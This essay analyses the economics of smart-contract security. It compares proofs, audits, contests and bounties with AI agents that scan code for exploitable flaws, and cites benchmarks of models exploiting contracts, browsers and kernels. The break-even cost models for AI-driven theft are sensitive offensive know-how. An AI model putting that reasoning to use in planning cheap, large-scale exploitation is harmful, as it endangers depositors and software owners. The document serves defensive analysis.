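| Balancer, November 2025 | $121 million | Two rules about shares in the pools that thieves later robbed | No, both rules held |
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Properties of an early version of the Safe wallet, including its signature checks | No, the signatures were genuine |
| Aave, April 2026 | Up to $230 million forecast, most of it probably avoided | Properties of selected contracts | No, the contracts worked as written |
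| Euler, March 2023 | $197 million | Unclear; Certora had reviewed the code, probably before launch | No, developers added the faulty function later |

No attacker in these four cases broke a property that somebody had proved for the code in use, but this is only weak evidence that proofs are reliable. A correct proof about deployed code means the property cannot be broken, so an exception would require a mistake in the prover, the compiler or an assumption. Such mistakes happen. The Certora Prover, for example, accepted a false property of a 28-line contract. Even if the four cases were a random sample, they would be consistent with such mistakes causing up to half of all losses among verified protocols.

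The list also can't show whether verified protocols lose less than others, because it omits protocols that have never been robbed. If the usual risk of a breach in the first six months is 4%, a researcher would need about 75 verified protocols with no breaches in that period to be 95% confident that their risk is lower. The researcher would have to compare them with unverified protocols of similar size and complexity, since a team that can pay for months of proof work probably takes other precautions. Certora's public index of reports would be a good starting point, but each proof covers one version of the code, so the researcher would have to check which version was running when the money was at risk.

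## The price of finding a bug, in contracts and in ordinary software

A thief who uses an AI agent to scan many contracts makes money if

```
p × V  >  c
```

where p is the chance that a scan finds an exploitable flaw, V is what the average exploit takes, and c is the cost of a scan. The search of 2,849 recent tokens by Xiao and colleagues gives a value for each term. GPT-5 cost $1.22 a scan and found two flaws, worth $1,847 each on average. The last column below is for a bounty hunter, who reports flaws to a contract's developers for a reward. It assumes that the reward is 10% of the money at risk.

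| | Thief | Bounty hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of scanning per flaw found | $1,738 | $1,738 |
| Average earnings per flaw | $1,847 | $185 |
| Profit or loss per flaw | $109 profit | $1,553 loss |
| Money at risk needed to break even | $1,738 | $17,380 |

The thief's profit is too small to support a conclusion, because with only two finds, the long-run cost per flaw could plausibly be anything from about $480 to $14,000. The value of a flaw also depends on when somebody finds it. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's pools held the most money.

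### Cheaper and stronger models

Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of every scan fell by as much, GPT-5's $1,738 per flaw would become about $520. The cost may not fall by as much, because the 70.2% applies to successful exploits and almost all of the 2,849 scans found nothing. An attacker can save more by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw. Stronger models also find flaws that earlier ones missed, which raises p, and drain more pools with the same flaw, which raises V.

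Exploiting a contract known to be flawed is already very cheap. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case. If only one contract in 1,000 had a flaw, the same agent would spend $2,390 on average to find one, even if it never missed a flaw.

As scans get cheaper, thieves and bounty hunters can both break even on smaller contracts, but the gap between them remains. If c fell to a tenth, the thief would break even at $174 and the hunter at $1,738. Contracts between those two thresholds would be worth robbing but not worth checking for a bounty.

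### Who gains from a scan

Gervais and Zhou compare a thief and a bounty hunter who race to exploit or report the same flaw, using the same tool and with equal chances of winning. They assume that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 is flawed and that a bounty is 10% of the money at risk. To break even, the thief needs targets worth 2 × $3 / 0.001 = $6,000, and the hunter needs targets worth $60,000. A theft of $100,000 would also pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300. They conclude that attackers would have the advantage unless bounties approached the full value at risk or defenders' costs fell to a tenth.

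Real bounties are probably smaller than 10% of the money at risk. Immunefi reports a median reward of $20,000 for a critical bug and a median theft of $2.2 million in 2024 and 2025. The reward is 0.9% of the theft, although the bugs that hunters reported may have threatened less money than the median theft took. At 0.9%, the hunter in the table would need about $190,000 at risk to break even. A hunter who always earned $20,000 per find would break even with one find in 16,000 scans at $1.22 each. But contracts with bounty programmes tend to be larger and better checked than the tokens in the experiment, so each scan costs more and finds less.

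The calculation by Gervais and Zhou leaves out the contract's owner. An owner who finds a flaw saves the full amount at risk, not a tenth of it, and can scan the code before deployment, when no thief can see it. If a contract will hold $1 million and there is a one in 1,000 chance that a scan would find a flaw, the $3 scan is worth $1,000 to the people whose money the contract will hold. The gap therefore matters most for contracts that nobody looks after. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of the first flawed token and found no way to contact the developer of the second.

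Owners also have to act early. In simulations by Gervais and Zhou, their agent running o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack with no delay, 27.0% with a day's delay and 21.0% with a week's. Their abstract reports a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range accounts for the chance that the agent finds nothing.

### Audits, contests and bounties

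Audit firms charge for their time, regardless of what they find. Aave says a single audit typically takes 30 to 60 days. An audit firm's main incentive to be thorough is its reputation. *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024) reports that auditors suffer short-term market losses after a client is robbed, and that robbed clients often replace low-ranked auditors with top-ranked ones.

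In an audit contest, many researchers search the same code for a few weeks and share a prize pool according to what they find. The main hosts have been Code4rena, Sherlock, Cantina and Immunefi. In April 2026 Sherlock listed pools ranging from 13,500 to 550,000 dollar-pegged tokens. Researchers who report the same bug split its prize. Runtime Verification points out that a minor bug can therefore earn each of them less than a dollar, so they look for rare, serious bugs and may neglect code that seems unlikely to contain one.

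Immunefi's *Audit Competitions* compares 58 of its contests with 1,178 public reports from three leading audit firms:

| | Contests | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs found, average | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Serious bugs found, median | 2 | 0 |
| Cost per serious bug | $6,548 | About $66,000 |

Immunefi sells contests, which the comparison favours. The audit figure assumes every report costs $100,000. The contest figure leaves out Immunefi's fee and the time of participants who won nothing. The two groups also examined different code, and reviewers find more bugs in worse code.

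Two contests on code that auditors had already reviewed had very different results. In May 2025, 151 researchers competing for a $125,000 pool found nine serious bugs in a system by the blockchain project Flare. A review of part of that system a month earlier had found none. In the other contest, 936 people examined the fourth version of Aave for a $365,000 pool, and no valid findings remained after judging, according to Sherlock. Aave's owners paid for evidence that the code was sound, which a price per bug doesn't measure.

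A bug bounty begins when the contract goes live. Immunefi reports that 93.9% of bounty programmes at least five years old have paid for a critical bug, and that about half of all active programmes receive a report of one each year. Long-running programmes belong mostly to successful protocols with more money and more code, so the 93.9% figure may not apply to others. According to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July amid rising bug bounty* (2026), Immunefi's researchers earned $2.32 million in July 2026, about 2% of what thieves took that month.

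Verification companies also charge for time. In *Security Services for Aave v4*, Certora (2025) lists a price of $780,000 a year for one researcher or verification engineer and offers Aave the equivalent of 4.5 people for $2.39 million, a discount of about 32%. The work combines proofs with manual review and fuzzing. Certora (2023) reported preventing 28 significant bugs for Aave in 18 months. At the $1.5 million a year it charged next, those bugs would have cost about $80,000 each, similar to Immunefi's figure for audits.

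### How AI has changed the market

Zellic, an audit firm, says that some of its competitors now perform worse than the best language models, while charging thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for small reviews. It also says that about 70% of the bugs in its own audits are coding mistakes, which models find easily, and that models do worse on flaws in a protocol's design. Zellic has a commercial interest in this distinction because it sells the harder kind of review, but the distinction fits the results of Peng and colleagues, whose agents did best on flaws within a single function.

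The audit contest business is shrinking or changing. Code4rena announced on May 13, 2026 that it would close, and Immunefi is taking over its clients and researchers (ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*). AI may not be the main reason. Code4rena had already stopped charging a platform fee, and Tong argued in *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* that such platforms are simple software and work better as a public good than as a business. Sherlock's documentation now lists its contests under "deprecated" and gives an "audit engine" as the replacement.

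Aave Labs ran three AI tools on the third and fourth versions of its protocol. The tools reported 71 problems, of which 20 were real, all of them minor. Every finding rated high or critical was a false alarm. The tools did better on Aave's less heavily audited code, as one would expect if earlier reviewers had already removed most of the flaws from the third and fourth versions. The results for those versions are therefore weak evidence of how the tools would do on new code.

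Cheap scans make repeated checking practical. Scanning 20 contracts every month at $3 per scan costs $720 a year. According to Zellic, some teams now want an audit for every change to their code. Euler's developers added the fatal function after most of the reviews, which supports auditing every change. A scan doesn't fix the flaws it finds, however. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best result was 43.7% for exploiting flaws but only 23.4% for patching them.

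### Machine-written bug reports

With AI, writing a plausible bug report also takes almost no effort, but somebody still has to check it. Elastic, a software company, says a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report. Cosmos Labs, which develops blockchain software, received 20 to 50 reports a day after a 900% increase, according to *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (Gülen, 2026). At Elastic's rate, checking them would take 10 to 50 hours of work a day.

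Google has frozen its bounty programme for open-source software. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) writes that technology companies complain of a flood of poorly researched reports that hides the real flaws.

Many reports that rely on AI are good, though. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents in 2025. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty programme in which the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66% in a few months. A ban on AI would therefore turn away useful reports along with bad ones.

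Some platforms require a deposit with each submission instead. *Bug Bounty Program on Sherlock*, a proposal to Aave's token holders, requires a stake of 250 USDC with every report of a serious flaw. Suppose the hunter loses the stake if the report is wrong and earns $20,000 if it is right. The hunter would then break even with about 80 wrong reports for each right one, and would profit if more than about 1.2% of reports were right.

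Contract developers can filter reports better by requiring, as A1 does, an exploit that works on a copy of the blockchain. This excludes most false reports without a deposit. For flaws that nobody can profit from, like MakerDAO's, they can ask for a test that breaks a stated invariant.

### When a proof is worth its price

The value of a proof depends on how much money it protects and how likely a theft is without it. Immunefi estimates that bugs in contracts and blockchains cost 0.66% of all deposits in 2025, excluding the largest operational failures. If a proof prevents half of such losses, it saves 0.33% of deposits a year. Half is close to the share that Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues thought tools of this kind might have prevented. The table applies Certora's list price to work described in earlier sections, and its discounted price to the Aave offer.

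| Work | Time | Cost | Deposits needed to break even in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Zcash's main Orchard circuit, with AI's help | 2 person-weeks | $30,000 | $9 million |
| Certora's engineers at Euler | 1 person-year | $780,000 | $236 million |
| Verification of MakerDAO's Vat for StarkNet | 14 person-months | $910,000 | $276 million |
| Certora's offer for Aave's fourth version | 4.5 person-years | $2.39 million | $724 million |

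If the code stays the same for three years, the proof needs only a third of these deposits. But the estimate is generous because it assumes that the engineers choose the right properties, and Balancer's engineers did not. The risk is also higher than average for a new protocol with complicated code, and lower for an old, simple one.

Small, critical functions are the best place to start. A one-line specification would have exposed the fault in Cetus's library. At Certora's price, a day of work costs about $3,000. Even if engineers had spent a day on each of 1,000 functions before reaching the faulty one, the work would have cost about $3 million, compared with the $223 million stolen.

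The company behind a protocol pays for the proof, but depositors usually bear the loss from a hack. The company may therefore decline to buy a proof that would be worth the price to its users. It still has some reason to buy one, because a hack can cause it losses too. Immunefi reports that the median token of a hacked project lost 61% of its value within six months.

### From contracts to browsers and kernels

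Xiao and colleagues argue that automated attacks on contracts are an early sign of what will happen to other software. Exploiting either takes similar skills, such as following a program's logic over many steps and testing the limits of its inputs. As costs fall, they expect attackers to examine any code that leads to something valuable, including forgotten login libraries and obscure logging services. Open-source software would come first, and closed-source software would follow as agents get better at reconstructing programs from their compiled form.

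Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. With 21 of them, the model gained the ability to run any code it chose within the engine's process, which is roughly equivalent to taking over a browser tab. No other model achieved this with the same software and limits. In a second test, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs, Mythos Preview exploited 157 within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

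Both tests gave the models information about the flaw beforehand. The first also gave them the repair, and the second switched off some of the usual defences. The results therefore show skill at exploiting flaws but don't give a value for p, the chance of finding one. They do match a common real situation, in which attackers can use a company's published repair to work out the flaw and then attack computers that don't have the repair yet.

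The thief's calculation is different for ordinary software because he must turn access to a computer into money. Suppose a thorough scan of a server program costs $1,000 and finds a usable flaw 2% of the time. Each break-in takes $10,000 of work and has a 10% chance of producing a $200,000 ransom, so it earns $10,000 on average. With one potential victim, the scan earns an average of 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, which is less than it costs. With more than five such victims, it becomes profitable. Flaws in widely used software are therefore the most attractive, and each company that installs the repair reduces their value.

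| How ordinary software differs | What carries over from contracts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It is much larger | The break-even condition; proofs of small, critical parts | Scans for $1.22, and proofs of a whole system within months |
| Code, data and settings are often private | Exploits for browsers, kernels and other programs that an attacker can install | Rehearsal on an exact copy of the target |
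| Owners can repair it | Cheap, repeated scans, which are worth more if the owner can act on them | Flaws that stay open because the code is immutable |
| Attackers have to turn access into money | Skill at exploiting flaws | Simulated revenue and its doubling time |
| People can often stop or reverse a payment | Delays and withdrawal limits | Thefts that are complete within one transaction |

Proofs about ordinary software also cover only the properties that somebody thought to state.

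The last row is close to the view of the security expert Bruce Schneier, who calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) because "a human process is actually a security feature". A clerk who questions a strange payment adds a check that the attacker can't rehearse on a private copy. The clerk also slows the attacker down, which makes thousands of small thefts less practical.

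The thefts from Bybit and Binance partly support this. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, an internal signing service approved the first payments with no person involved, and the attackers took billions of dollars within half an hour. But the three people who approved the Bybit transaction didn't stop it, because they all relied on the same altered website. Human approval protects money only if the person has time to refuse and gets the facts from a source that the attacker doesn't control. Companies that replace such people with AI agents to save time would lose some of this protection, particularly if the agents read the same data as the system they check.
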